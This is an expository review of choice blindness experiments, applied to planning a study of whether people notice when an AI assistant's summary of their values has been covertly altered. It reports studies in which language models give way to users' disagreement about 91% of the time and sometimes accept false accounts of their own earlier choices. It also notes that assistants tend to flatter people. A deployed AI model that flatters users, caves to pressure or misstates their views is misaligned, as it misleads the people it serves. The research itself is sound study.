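After American voters compared Clinton and Trump, the researchers used their answers to describe the voters themselves. In the paper version, Strandberg and colleagues counted each person's ratings for Clinton, for Trump and in an "open-minded" middle category, then asked the person to explain the total. The alterations had given almost everyone a mostly open-minded score. Two judges agreed that 94% of these people justified the score as their own, about the same as in the control group (90%), who were explaining their real scores. One who had favoured Clinton said, "I guess I fall somewhere in the middle". Someone who accepts a few altered answers may therefore also accept a general conclusion about herself based on them.

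Religion is a harder case, because many people live by their beliefs. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) report three studies that used the choice blindness method to manipulate religious beliefs and attitudes.

The table lists the rates for the other experiments and what the researchers counted. Where it gives two figures, the second includes changes that people identified afterwards.

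| Study | Participants and subject | What the researchers did | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merckelbach and colleagues | 78 students, psychological symptoms | Raised two ratings | People who did not notice in an interview | 63% |
| *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* | 60 students, bodily and psychological symptoms | Raised one rating, lowered another | People who accepted the rating in an interview | 82% raised, 67% lowered |
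| *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* | 80 people, everyday symptoms | Raised two ratings by two points | People who accepted both | 66% |
| *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, first experiment | 67 people, own rule-breaking | Changed two answers | Changes that people missed | 14.9%, then 9.7% |
| *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, after a week | 37 people, own rule-breaking | Changed two answers | Changes that people missed | 36.5%, then three cases |
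| Sauerland and colleagues, adolescents | 87 pupils, choice of chair | Swapped one choice | Pupils who wrote no objection | 90%, then 44% |
| Sauerland and colleagues, children | 117 children, choice of toy | Swapped two choices | Swaps that children did not point out | 46%, then 40% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, on paper | 69 voters, candidates' traits | Made most ratings more moderate, discussed about three | Discussed changes that people did not correct | 88% |
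| Strandberg and colleagues, online | 405 voters, candidates' traits | Made five ratings more moderate | Changes that people did not correct | 59% |

### Why an average would mislead

Some of these rates are shares of people and others are shares of changes. If everyone in a study has two altered answers and accepts each independently with a probability of 60%, then people accept 60% of the changes, 36% of people accept both, and 84% accept at least one. A researcher could publish any of the three as the rate of choice blindness. The moral survey's 69% was the share of people who accepted at least one reversal, while the 66% in the bogus program experiment was the share who accepted both changes. The share of individual changes accepted in that experiment was therefore at least 66%, and higher if anyone accepted only one.

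The studies also differed in what counted as noticing a change. Pupils had to write an objection on a sheet of paper meant for their reasons. Children only had to tell the experimenter that she had made a mistake. Researchers told voters who hesitated over a paper form that they could change the answer, and counted the change as noticed only if the voter then corrected it. A correction counted even if the voter didn't suspect anything, and none of the voters using paper forms did. Those who made corrections said they had marked the form wrongly or changed their minds.

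An average can hide large differences between people in the same experiment. The online voters corrected about two of their five altered ratings on average, but 154 of the 405 corrected none and 71 corrected all five. If users of an assistant divide in the same way, an overall miss rate of 59% would not show that one group approves whatever it sees and another checks every line.

### Firm views and large changes

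In both the Swedish tablet survey and the Argentine web survey, people caught more changes to answers they held firmly. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that confidence and strength of agreement together distinguish answers that are easy to alter from those that are very hard to alter. They also found that women were harder to mislead than men.

Taking sides is a less reliable sign that people hold their views firmly. Among the online voters, supporters of Clinton and of Trump each corrected about 2.3 of their five altered ratings, while people whose answers were mostly neutral corrected 1.5. Strandberg and colleagues think this is probably because the program changed neutral people's answers less, rather than because of conviction. It moved answers towards the middle of the scale, and neutral answers were already closer to it. The moral survey also has this problem of differing sizes of change.

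The size of the change seems to matter less than one might expect. Sauerland and colleagues gave some pupils two chairs that looked much alike (rated 8.1 out of 10 for similarity on average) and others two that looked quite different (rated 4.1). There was no significant difference in how many pupils noticed the swap. Two other experiments moved people's ratings by about a third of the scale. People missed 41% of the changes when Sagana and colleagues altered ratings of faces, but at least 78% when Hall and colleagues altered answers to an election survey. Since the changes were similar in size, something else about the two tasks must matter a good deal.

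Students accepted raised symptom ratings more often than lowered ones, so the direction of a change may matter too. Almost anyone can think of a bad night that would support a higher rating for poor sleep, while lowering the rating contradicts something the person remembers feeling. But the difference may also come from the original ratings. Those raised had to start fairly low and those lowered fairly high, so the lowered ratings may have concerned the symptoms that bothered students most, which they would know best. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to start from ratings near the middle and choose the direction at random.

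People are probably less likely to notice a change that flatters them. Strandberg and colleagues told voters they were "open-minded", and note that the result might have been different if they had called the same answers "wishy-washy". This is a particular concern with AI assistants, which often praise people.

### Whether the statement matters to the person

The direct evidence that people notice more when a subject matters to them is weak, although the idea is plausible. Sauerland and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of their adolescent participants that the headmaster would use their choices to decide what to buy for the school. The other half only said which objects they preferred. Of those who expected real consequences, 11.1% objected at the time, compared with 9.5% of the others. After the later questionnaire, the rates were 57.8% and 54.8%. Neither difference was significant.

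With the younger children, the researchers compared questions about preference ("Which do you like better?") with questions of fact, such as which animal was faster. Children noticed 57.3% of the swaps to their preferences at the time and 51.3% of the swaps to their factual answers, again not a significant difference. Afterwards the gap was wider (65.0% against 54.7%), but its significance depended on the statistical model used.

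In a third swap, they gave each child an eraser as a present, but not the one the child had chosen. Among the 7- and 8-year-olds, 56.3% of those who had said which eraser they liked better objected, compared with 30.8% of those who had answered a factual question. Among the 9- and 10-year-olds, the difference was reversed (50.0% against 65.4%). Neither difference was significant, and they are weak evidence for a general rule.

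Sauerland and colleagues consider it a possible reason for these results that chairs and toys do not matter enough, though they mention that the children were excited about the task while the adolescents were not. Following Merckelbach and colleagues, they also suggest that ambiguity could play a part. Ambiguity may help explain why the rates for symptoms and misdeeds are so far apart. Both subjects are personal, but someone who has never stolen a bicycle can check an altered answer against that fact, while no definite fact settles whether a headache every other week deserves a 2 or a 4.

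On this reading, an assistant's false statement about what someone did should be harder to slip past them than one about how much they value something. But the experiments did not deliberately vary ambiguity, and in some experiments people also missed many changes to plain facts.

### Delay, and reading or hearing the statement

Delay generally makes changes harder to catch. When the researchers waited a week before questioning people about their misdeeds, the share of changes missed at the time rose from 14.9% to 36.5%. These were separate experiments with different people, so the delay may not account for the whole difference. People also recognised most of the changes in the end. After the week's delay they missed 27 changes at first, but accepted only three even in retrospect. (The researchers give the three as 8.1%, which fits three of the 37 people better than three of the 74 changes.)

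Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) followed the effect over a longer period in *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*. Participants watched a film of an assault and typed a description of it. The experimenter secretly changed up to four details, such as the victim's build, and later gave each participant a printout of the altered description to read before an interview about it. The table combines objections at the time with changes that participants identified afterwards. The range for the last experiment covers both ways of counting.

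| Time between writing and reading | Participants | Changes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half an hour | 29 | 89% |
| 48 hours | 40 | 88% |
| About a month | 32 | 36–52% |

People noticed far fewer changes after a month, but a delay of two days made no difference. The researchers again ran the three experiments one after another instead of randomly assigning people to a delay, and they replaced one of the altered details in the last experiment. But the drop is large, and Sagana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people also accepted more changes after two weeks than after one day.

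*Deceiving suspects about the content of their alibis* (Sauerland, Mehlkopf and colleagues, 2016) reports much lower detection rates. Its 90 participants walked around a university building for 15 minutes, some stealing an envelope on the way, and then wrote an alibi. About three days later, an experimenter questioned them about six statements from it, three of which she had altered, for example by changing somebody's brown hair to blonde. Detection rates ranged from 1% to 36%, whereas the witnesses had caught most changes after a delay almost as long.

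This may be partly because the witnesses read their statements while the suspects only heard theirs. In an experiment by Christianson and colleagues, described by Sagana and colleagues, participants were told to look for mistakes in a transcript of what they had said. Those who read it aloud found 71.6% of the changes, and those who listened to the experimenter read it found 15%. A listener cannot slow down or go back to an odd sentence. If the same is true of AI assistants, users could miss far more changes in a summary that a voice assistant reads out than in one shown on a screen. A test with written summaries would then be a poor guide to how often people miss changes in spoken ones.

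In the alibi study, people who had told the whole truth did not catch more changes than people who had left something out, though the researchers had expected them to because keeping up a false story takes effort. People who had stolen the envelope did catch fewer changes than people who had not. By contrast, *Fabrication Puts Suspects at Risk* (Sauerland, Schell-Leugers and Sagana, 2015) found a difference between true and false answers. It asked 80 people to make up some of their answers about past misdeeds, and a week later they missed more changes to the invented answers than to the true ones. The results may differ because the people with an alibi had mostly described things they really saw, even if they left out the pigeonholes. A user who exaggerates a little when describing herself to an assistant, say for a job application, may be more like the people who invented answers.

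### Recalling a choice before seeing it again

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 management and engineering students. In one of the three rounds with a swapped photograph, the interviewer returned the photograph face down and helped the student recall making the choice. Students detected the swap far more often in that round.

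The interviewer asked the student to hear the original question again, picture the two faces and describe what happened next. If the student mentioned looking at the eyes, the interviewer might ask how, and whether the rest of the face was in view. Every question was about how the student had chosen, not why. After 17 to 45 minutes, the student turned the photograph over.

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after this guided recall (80%) and 16 of 48 without it (33%). (The description of the method gives totals of 24 and 46 instead.) Many of these detections came only when the interviewer asked questions at the end. When they first saw the photograph, students objected to 8 of the 25 swaps after guided recall (32%) and 5 of the 48 without it (10%).

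Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can gain access to the process with help. The result supports a more modest conclusion at least as well: people who spend half an hour thinking about a face remember which face it was. Researchers could test between the two by having another group talk about the faces for just as long without describing how they chose. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false. The researchers explain that keeping the interviewer unaware would have required a second person to perform the trick. They also point out that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces, but an interviewer can encourage doubt without describing a face.

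Guided recall improved detection more in Petitmengin's study than asking for reasons did in the Swedish tablet experiments. Petitmengin's students recalled their choice before they saw the false photograph, whereas people in the tablet experiments gave their reasons with the altered answer in front of them. To help a user notice changes, an assistant could ask her to restate her view before showing her a summary. Researchers testing ordinary use should not do this, because it would make people seem more observant than they normally are.

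### What to expect from a summary of someone's values

None of these experiments used an AI assistant, so any estimate for one is an inference. The best basis for an estimate is probably the surveys in which people saw an altered rating soon after giving it and could easily correct it. In these surveys, which include the moral survey, the Swedish tablet experiments, and the Argentine and American web surveys, people accepted between 44% and 59% of the changes. If a tester reverses fairly firm ratings of values in a written summary a few minutes after people give them, people might therefore accept about half of the reversals, though anything from a third to two thirds would be unsurprising.

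Several things could push the result outside that range. People may correct more if they expect assistants to make mistakes or have something at stake. They should correct less if their values are weakly held, the delay is long or the summary is spoken. Judging by the experiments with symptoms, people may also let more changes pass when the statements are about feelings rather than values. Some people who let a change pass will have noticed it.

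There is less evidence on other alterations and other kinds of self-description. The nearest evidence on added reasons comes from an experiment cited by Sagana and colleagues, in which people accepted entirely new material in transcripts of their own statements, as well as changes to what they had said. Detection rates ranged from 27.5% to 55.0%. They also cite a study in which people tended to accept altered fragments of their own diaries as real memories, which suggests that people also miss changes to accounts of their everyday habits. The experiments described here did not alter what people said about their own personality traits or the reasons they had given for a view. People commonly ask an assistant to put both into words, and anyone testing them would need a pilot study to get even a rough estimate of the detection rate.

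## Examining the reasons people give afterwards

Suppose two people rate security above freedom, and both confirm a summary altered to put freedom first. When the assistant asks why, one explains that she has never trusted a state that watches everybody. The other replies that nobody who is afraid to walk home at night is free. Neither objected, so both get the same detection score, but only the first is defending the altered answer, while the second is still defending her original one. A third person might say only that both matter, which would fit either answer.

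A low detection rate is more worrying if people go on to give reasons for the altered view. People who miss an alteration but still give reasons for their original view have approved a wrong sentence and kept their opinion. If they defend the altered view, the assistant may have changed what they think, or at least what they will say when asked later.

### How the reasons sound

In the face experiment, Johansson and colleagues found almost no difference between how people explained swapped photographs and how they explained their real choices, although the Lund researchers had expected large differences. The explanations were similar in length, amount of laughter and use of the past tense. The one exception was that people commented on their own choice more often when the photograph had been swapped, typically by questioning their motives, but they did so in only 5% of those explanations.

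In 2006, Johansson, Hall and other Lund researchers searched more thoroughly, using new recordings of 80 people who each explained six choices between faces, three of which had been swapped. They excluded the swaps that people noticed and some unusable recordings, which left 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Some participants gave brief explanations, averaging 20 words. With others, the interviewer nodded and asked what else they had thought of, and those explanations averaged 97 words.

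Explanations of swapped choices differed little from explanations of real ones, although someone inventing a reason might be expected to hesitate more, stay vaguer and use simpler language. The researchers compared the two on more than 30 measures, including pauses, pronouns and hedges such as "perhaps". Only nouns and positive adjectives differed significantly, and only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. In an explanation of average length, that is a difference of about one noun and one positive adjective.

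Neither difference appeared in the recordings from the first face experiment, and neither is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With so many measures, two or three such differences would probably appear by chance. But the same methods found more than twenty differences between the explanations of men and women, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

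The most radical reading of this result is that people make up their reasons for real choices too, by the same process. In a reply to a commentary on the study, Hall and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis for further experiments. They say they would have preferred to find clear differences between the two kinds of explanation, which might have helped them recognise confabulation elsewhere. Alternatively, people may have been reporting the reasons for their original choice in both cases, but that is hard to believe because so many explanations matched the face they were holding. A more mundane explanation seems to me at least as likely as either of these.

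People were saying what was attractive about the photograph in front of them, whether or not they had chosen it. Such remarks sound much the same either way, so their similarity may reveal little about how people make their real choices.

Moore and Haggard, in *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said'*, also urge caution. They argue that people hardly care which of two strangers is more attractive, and that it is easier to find a new reason than to conclude that one's own action went wrong. People may also have suspected a swap and not wanted to tell the experimenter. They proposed moral decisions as a more convincing test. The moral survey later tested these, and about half of its participants argued at least once for the opposite of what they had marked.

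Whichever interpretation is right, researchers can't identify the reasons given for altered answers by listening for hesitation or vagueness. They have to compare each reason's content with both the original answer and the altered one.

### What the reasons are about

Johansson and colleagues began examining these reasons by placing participants' explanations of swapped photographs on a spectrum. One end held reasons that could apply only to the face in the photograph the participant was holding, and the other held reasons that could apply only to the face the participant had chosen. Remarks that would suit either woman, such as praise for a nice face, fell in between.

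Wu similarly examined written reasons in his experiment with swapped AI responses. The experiment imitated the work AI companies pay for when training models on human preferences. After each of the four swaps, the 50 participants had to type why the response they had supposedly chosen was better. The table shows what they wrote in the 200 swapped rounds.

| Wu's class | What the written reason contained | Reasons |
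|---|---|---|
| Detected | A statement that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Recall | Content from the response they had chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Accepted | Content from the response on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Generic | General praise that would suit either response | 71 (35.5%) |

Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps. But the raters could trace 111 of the participants' 182 reasons to one of the two responses, and 62% of those 111 came from the response the participant had actually chosen.

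One reason in the "accepted" class concerned the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant had chosen a response about the planet Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning sky and which people came to associate with the Devil. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, outshone in the night sky only by the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate, and cited the comparison with the moon and the sun. The chosen response contained no such comparison, so the comparison cannot have been the reason for the choice. If the participant had praised only the mention of a bright object in the sky, the reason would have fitted both responses.

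It is less clear why so many people gave reasons that came from their real choice. Wu suggests that they remembered that choice implicitly, without being able to identify the swap. Some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Others may have settled on a reason while choosing and typed it without reading the new page, which appeared less than a second later. These people would have missed the swap without ever accepting the other response as their own.

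At least some participants knew more than they revealed in their written reasons. Eleven objected to at least one swap, and another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so 40% of participants showed some awareness. Wu considers silent noticing irrelevant to training AI models, because an annotator who notices a wrong label and says nothing leaves it in the data. But silent noticing would change the conclusion of a test of whether people recognise their own views.

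The 91% also depends on strict scoring. Participants counted as noticing the swap only if they wrote explicitly that the response was not the one they had chosen. Someone who called the response inaccurate or unhelpful, just after supposedly preferring it, counted as having missed the swap. The first round of scoring labelled every reason without an explicit objection "confabulated", including the 69 that the second round traced to the participant's real choice.

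Language models did the scoring. This was probably adequate for finding explicit objections, where two models agreed on every case, but tracing a reason to its source takes more judgement. Four models made the first classification, and Wu reports checking every case manually but gives no agreement statistic. Three more models then re-examined only the "accepted" class and reclassified 13 reasons. If all 13 left that class, it originally held 55 reasons, and almost a quarter of them were reclassified. The "recall" class was not re-examined and may contain as many mistakes. Models can also agree because they make the same errors, and Wu acknowledges that human raters should check a sample.

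Finally, the participants judged AI text about subjects such as Lucifer and Columbus rather than describing themselves, and had little reason to care which response was better. The texts also differed in many details, which made it easy for raters to trace a reason to one text or the other. A value statement and its reversal share almost all their words, so raters would have to go by which side a reason supports. People who have held a view for years may already have reasons for it, which would put more reasons in the "recall" class, but no experiment has yet tested this with an assistant's summary.

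### Why language models cannot replace participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, but Wu's experiment with fifteen models shows why using language models as the participants in such a test would not work. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. The next message thanked it for preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger.

Nine models almost never accepted this false account, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Wu then repeated the test with the model's choice left in the conversation but its reasoning removed. Four of the fifteen models accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false account, and one accepted it less often than before. Wu concludes that some models had caught the error by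 comparing the new message with their earlier text, while others could work out the answer again from the two responses.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. In this version, the message stated the model's choice correctly, but the user called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models that received this version as planned, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Models that had reliably corrected a false account of their choice changed that choice when a user disagreed with it.

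The 91% for people is not comparable to the 91.4% for models, because the people overlooked a swap or let it pass, while the models complied with an open request. When people miss an alteration, they have usually forgotten their exact answer or are not checking it. A model has its exact words in the conversation unless the researchers remove them. Researchers could produce almost any rate by choosing the model, the wording and what stays in the conversation, and they would have no way of telling which rate applied to people.

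Telling a model to behave like a forgetful person would not solve this problem, because the researchers would have to decide how forgetful to make it, which is what they are trying to find out. The fifteen models are no longer current, and newer ones may give different rates, but this problem would remain. Simulated participants are still useful for finding broken buttons and ambiguous instructions before real people take part.

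### Forgetting where a reason came from

People who give a reason that comes from an assistant's text aren't always confabulating, because they may have read the reason, found it convincing and forgotten where they read it. In the farming study, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent, but nobody asked them directly where their arguments had come from.

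In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people this kind of question. In the first session, participants listed five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, using a few keywords per idea. They worked alone on half of the problems and took their ideas from a chatbot for the rest. Then they wrote one sentence about each idea, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

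About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they had to say whether the idea was their own or came with AI support, and answer the same question about the wording. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers for each of the four ways of working.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
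|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea, they correctly identified whose idea it was only 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They usually claimed it as theirs. Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than when people did everything themselves, at about 0.6 to 1 compared with about 12 to 1.

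Psychologists explain such mistakes with a theory of source monitoring. According to this theory, people infer where a memory came from, because the source isn't stored directly in the memory. They rely on details such as what a text looked like, where they were, how they felt or how hard they had to think. So they are more likely to take an idea as their own if they remember the effort of working it out than if they remember reading it in a chat window.

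These clues agree when a person does all the work alone or leaves it all to the chatbot, but they conflict when the two share the work. Someone who turns the chatbot's keywords into a sentence has to think about them, and a week later she may remember thinking about them but forget that they came from the chatbot. If the chatbot instead writes the sentence to express her idea, its wording may make the idea seem foreign to her too.

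A statistical model that separates memory from guessing gave similar results. People remembered the source of the idea for an estimated 39% of the sentences they recognised, and the source of the wording for 62%. When they guessed, they tended to attribute ideas to themselves and wording to the AI.

Some of the difference between ideas and wording may come from the test, which showed people the full sentences again but not the keywords. Many also relied on more than memory, and 58% mentioned judging by writing style. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that style explains much, because people asked to spot AI text usually succeed only 50 to 55% of the time. But those people were judging strangers' writing, and it should be easier to tell a chatbot's sentences from one's own.

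Participants had little sense of how often they were wrong. Their average confidence about the source of an idea was 85 out of 100 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written up a chatbot's idea. In the second case, they were about as confident when wrong as when right. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

An assistant that adds a reason to somebody's statement creates the same kind of mixture. If a woman writes that she doesn't eat meat and the assistant adds that this is because of the climate, she may later remember the climate as her own reason. She would then be wrong about where the reason came from, even if she does care about the climate. The effect could be weaker than in Zindulka and colleagues' study, since someone who has avoided meat for ten years has presumably thought about why. Researchers can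 ask participants in the final questionnaire whether they thought of each reason before or after reading the summary, but a confident answer is not good evidence that they remember correctly.

### A coding procedure

Researchers first have to decide when to ask for reasons, because asking can change what people accept. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students AI suggestions for improving a data analysis proposal. Half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, for example by citing invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones, while students who also had to justify each decision in writing adopted 41%. Having to justify their decisions did not make students reject more of the sound suggestions.

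In the Swedish tablet experiments, explaining an answer made no significant difference to how often people corrected it. The students in Tao and colleagues' study knew they were judging an AI's advice and could find its flaws by thinking about it, but thinking about an opinion does not necessarily remind people what they answered. It is still safer to ask for reasons only after participants have confirmed or edited every line of the summary.

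The following procedure then sorts the reasons by the answer they support.

1. Someone who does not code the reasons removes any objections or remarks about the summary, so that the raters see only the reason itself. The objections count towards detection.
2. For each reason, the program shows the raters the original answer and the altered one, in random order and labelled A and B. The raters do not know which of the two the participant gave, which one the participant saw or which group the participant was in.
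3. The raters decide whether the reason supports only A, only B or is untraceable. Untraceable reasons include those that fit both answers and those that fit neither.
4. At least two people code every reason independently, after practising on reasons from a pilot study.
5. The researchers calculate how well the raters agree before anyone discusses the disagreements.
6. The raters code the reasons from the faithful control in the same way, mixed in with the others.

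The table applies this to a participant who agreed that security matters more than freedom and then saw an altered summary in which she disagreed.

| Her reason | Code once the labels are revealed |
|---|---|
| "You can't enjoy freedom if you're afraid to leave the house." | Original |
| "A government that promises safety always wants something in return." | Altered |
| "You need some of each, really." | Untraceable |
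| "It's just how I was brought up." | Untraceable |

Johansson and colleagues' study is a good model for training the raters. Three people first coded the explanations without training, and the researchers used their comments to refine the definitions. Three new raters received definitions and examples before coding the same material. The researchers counted a reason as belonging to one particular face only if all three agreed. This rule gives the most reliable examples of confabulation, but it puts every disputed case in the untraceable class, so a study should also report the result by majority vote.

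The percentage of cases on which raters agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In Wu's experiment with language models, two models classified the replies and agreed on 95.8% of them, but kappa was only 0.77. Those figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 82% by chance, presumably because most of the replies belonged to one class. For three or more raters, researchers can use Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a similar correction. Johansson and colleagues reported it alongside two other statistics because no measure is generally accepted as the best.

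Even perfect agreement would not show that a reason came from the text it fits. Two responses to the same question share much of their content, so a reason for one will sometimes fit the other by accident. Wu had 300 reasons from unaltered rounds but traced sources only for the reasons from swapped rounds. The raters could have measured how often accidental matches occur by also comparing those 300 with the response that was not on the page. Some of the 69 reasons in the "recall" class may be accidental matches.

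This baseline is easy to obtain with the protocol for altered summaries. The program chooses the target statements before it assigns people to groups, so it can also generate the altered line that each person in the faithful control would have seen. The figures below are invented and assume 100 reasons in each group.

| Group | Fits only the original | Fits only the altered answer | Untraceable |
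|---|---|---|---|
| Altered summary | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Faithful control | 55 | 8 | 37 |

In the control group, the raters judged that eight reasons fit only the altered position, which these people had neither taken nor read. If everyone in the other group had still been explaining their original answer, the raters should have found about eight such reasons there too. They found 35, so the alteration accounts for about 27 reasons in every 100. This comparison should include people who corrected the altered line, because those who let it pass may have held weaker views from the start.

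The baseline also accounts for people whose opinions are more complicated than their ratings. Someone who puts security first can still distrust a state that watches everybody, and might mention that distrust even after an accurate summary. Raters would attribute that reason to the altered answer, but such people should be about as common in the control group.

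## Measuring whether the altered answer lasts

Someone who gives a reason for the altered answer may return to her first opinion as soon as the chat ends, or she may still hold the new one a month later. A follow-up can test whether she repeats the altered answer, misremembers her first one, or behaves differently. Each needs its own measurement, because any of them can happen without the others.

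To see whether she repeats the altered answer, researchers have her rate the same statement again. If she put 80 for "Security matters more than freedom" and the summary said 27, a later rating of 60 has moved 20 of the 53 points towards the altered answer. For a whole group, persistence is the part of the first shift that is still there later:

persistence = shift at the later measurement ÷ shift at the end of the first session,

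after subtracting the control group's ordinary drift from both. In an invented example, ratings in the altered-summary group have moved 18 points towards the altered answers by the end of the session and are still 12 points closer a week later. The figures for the faithful control are 3 and 4 points. The shift therefore falls from 15 points to 8, and persistence is 53%. This percentage means little if the first shift was only a point or two, so a study should report the points as well.

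To see whether a participant's memory has changed, researchers ask what she answered on the first form. When Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach asked this about ratings of faces, people who had not challenged altered ratings almost never remembered them as their original ones. But people also adjust their memories to fit their present opinions, as Bem and McConnell's students did. A participant who answers 30 now and says she answered 30 last week may be remembering the altered summary, or she may have changed her mind and assume she always thought so. Comparing her group with the one that saw openly labelled suggestions helps to separate these two explanations. If ratings moved as far in both groups, but fewer people in the labelled-suggestion group misremember their first answers, the words "You said" probably changed people's memories directly.

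Behaviour is harder to measure. A stated intention to vote for a party is still only an answer. A better test would be a choice that requires giving something up, such as dividing a £5 bonus between a civil liberties group and a charity for victims of crime. Someone who has described what she wants from work could choose which job advertisements to read in full. Such choices also depend on many things other than the value being studied, so researchers need more participants to detect an effect.

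### Later in the same session

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) used the card trick with photographs of faces, then had people choose between the same pairs again. In an experiment of this design, people abandoned their first choice far more often after a swap than in unaltered pairs. Participants also rated the faces twice, straight after explaining each choice and again at the end, when the photographs appeared one at a time in random order. Johansson and colleagues wrote in 2011 that people rated the faces they had chosen well above the ones they had rejected, except where the experimenter had switched the photographs. In the switched pairs, the order was more or less reversed, even in the final ratings, when nothing showed which faces had been paired.

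Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, point out a weakness in the first set of ratings. The experimenter always began with the face the participant had apparently chosen, so someone who wanted to save effort could have rated the first face higher and then repeated those ratings at the end.

The design avoids a selection problem in older studies of how choosing affects preferences. Since the 1950s, psychologists had reported that people come to like an option more once they have chosen it. In the usual experiment, people rated some objects, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and rated everything again. Researchers dropped anyone whose choice contradicted the first ratings, then compared the rest with people who had only rated the objects twice. Chen and Risen objected that this removes people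 with weak preferences from one group and not the other, so the gap between the chosen and the rejected object can look wider even if nobody's preference has changed. In a choice blindness experiment, people whose preferences shift towards the photograph swapped in for their choice are shifting away from the one they actually chose, which this kind of selection cannot explain.

Taya and colleagues ran their own version with 32 young adults in Singapore. Participants chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer. For ten pairs, they only chose. For five others, the program then showed them the face they had chosen and asked them to type a reason for their choice. For the last five, it did the same with the face they had rejected. About six minutes later, participants rated all 40 faces individually in random order. Around two weeks later, 25 of them rated the faces again at home.

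The table shows how much higher these 25 people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's own ratings.

| After the choice | About 6 minutes later | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the chosen face | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the rejected face as if chosen | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Six minutes after a swap, people on average still preferred the face they had first chosen, but the swap had weakened that preference. They rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of swapped pairs, compared with 14.6% of unswapped pairs, but the difference was not significant.

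The first column also shows why a test with an assistant needs a group that sees no summary. The gap between explaining a real choice and explaining a swapped one is 0.53, but 0.23 of that came from explaining a real choice, which strengthened the preference. Compared with pairs where nothing further happened, the swap moved people by 0.30. A study whose only control group saw a faithful summary could easily attribute the whole 0.53 to the altered summary.

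Stille and colleagues found a larger effect with memories of a film. Participants discussed their answers about the kidnapping, including the altered ones, and then filled in a second questionnaire. Of the answers whose alteration they had not noticed, 68% moved in the altered direction. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed.

Two features of the design make this result more convincing. Each half of the participants had different statements altered, so each half served as the control for the other. The second questionnaire also used direct questions instead of a scale of agreement. For example, people had first marked how far they agreed that a yellow car stopped at the bus shelter, but now they had to say what colour the car was, so they couldn't put the mark back where they had last seen it.

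The 68% still overstates the effect. People who miss an altered answer are probably less sure of what they saw and would have changed more of their answers anyway, so 19% is too low a baseline for them. When participants had answered wrongly, the experimenter moved the answer towards the truth, and some of these participants may later have answered correctly because they remembered the film. Stille and colleagues also describe an online experiment by Cochran and others in which people picked a suspect from a set of photographs and later saw a different pick presented as theirs. Of those who didn't notice, 54% chose differently the next time, and 57% of these changes were towards the altered pick, so about 31% of this group moved towards it.

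### From single answers to a vote

An alteration could also affect opinions beyond the altered statement. Hall and colleagues tested this during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line, from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right, and then filled in the survey of twelve issues. For 113 of them, the experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers so that the form as a whole favoured the other side. Participants discussed some of these answers, added up the score with the experimenter, explained it, and marked their voting intention again. They corrected some answers, but 92% ended up with a score that contradicted their first position, and all of these people accepted it as their own.

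Among people with altered answers, voting intentions moved 15.9 millimetres towards the altered score on average, compared with 1.7 millimetres towards the real score among 47 people who discussed their real answers. One in ten of those with altered answers went from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, and 19% went from firm support to being undecided.

Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of these participants were willing to consider changing sides. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after their scores were altered, so the alteration did not move a quarter of the people counted. The average shift is a better measure of the alterations' effect. Participants gave their second answer at the end of the same conversation, and the experiment did not track how they later voted.

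Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. In their web survey, at least, they altered only two answers per person and moved them only slightly past the midpoint. That gives people much less reason to reconsider a vote than the seven altered answers and a total in the Swedish study. Argentine voters may also care less about such issues when they choose a party, in which case the Swedish result would not apply there however many answers the researchers changed.

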